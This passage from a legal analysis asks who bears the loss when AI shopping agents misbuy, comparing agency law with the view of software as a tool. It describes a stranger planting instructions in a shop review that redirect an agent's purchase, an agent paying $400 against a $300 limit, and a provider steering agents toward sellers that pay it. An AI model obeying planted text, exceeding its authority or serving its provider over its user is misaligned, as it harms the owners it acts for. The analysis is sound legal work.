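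**A third party misleads the agent.** A stranger hides instructions in a review on the shop's site, and they lead the agent to buy a different lens. If the shop had no part in this, it can argue that the owner's tool placed a valid order. Article 8 could cover this interference, but it would help the owner only if the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong. The owner could sue the stranger if the stranger can be found.

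If the stranger instead steals the agent's key and places the order directly, the order is not the owner's act, so section 9 should not attribute it to the owner. US law also limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It is less clear whether a purchase counts as unauthorised when the owner gave the agent permission to use the card and someone else tricked the agent into making it.

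### Whether the law of human agency fits

Suppose an owner sends a human assistant to buy a lens for up to $300, and the assistant agrees to pay $400. The owner is generally not bound by the deal unless they gave the shop reason to believe the assistant could spend that much. If the owner gave no such reason, the assistant may have to compensate the shop. The assistant also has a duty of loyalty to the owner and must not take a secret commission for choosing a particular shop.

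If the law treats software as a tool, the owner may have to honour the $400 purchase, because the shop is dealing with the owner through a machine. The appeals court in Amazon v. Perplexity described Perplexity's Assistant as the user's tool, though the question there was who had accessed a computer.

Agency law has some advantages here. A mandate works much like a letter of authority, and a shop that has seen the limit in one can hardly claim to believe the agent could exceed it. The duty of loyalty also addresses a weakness that Proskauer identifies in the tool view. The official comments on the uniform act treat programming and use as a single source of intention, but now one company programs the agent and somebody else uses it. The company could make the agent prefer sellers that pay the company.

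But software can't own money or be sued, so if it exceeds its authority, it can't compensate the shop. Someone else would have to pay, most likely the company that provides the software. The Model Law leaves agency law intact for people who use a system on someone else's behalf, but describes the system itself as a tool without a will of its own. The US act's drafters were less definite. In 1999 they quoted a prediction that programs might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and wrote that courts could interpret "electronic agent" accordingly if that happened.

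Both approaches bind the owner to an ordinary purchase within the limits, including the lens that does not fit. If owners could disown such purchases, shops would have good reason to refuse agents. But leaving the whole loss with the owner is harder to justify, because the owner usually cannot inspect or repair the agent. Holding the owner to the contract and letting them recover the money from the provider would protect the shop and give the provider a reason to fix the fault. Providers' current terms mostly prevent owners from recovering the money. Proskauer suggests that competition may eventually lead to terms that favour users more, as happened in 2023, when major AI companies began to cover customers against some copyright claims.
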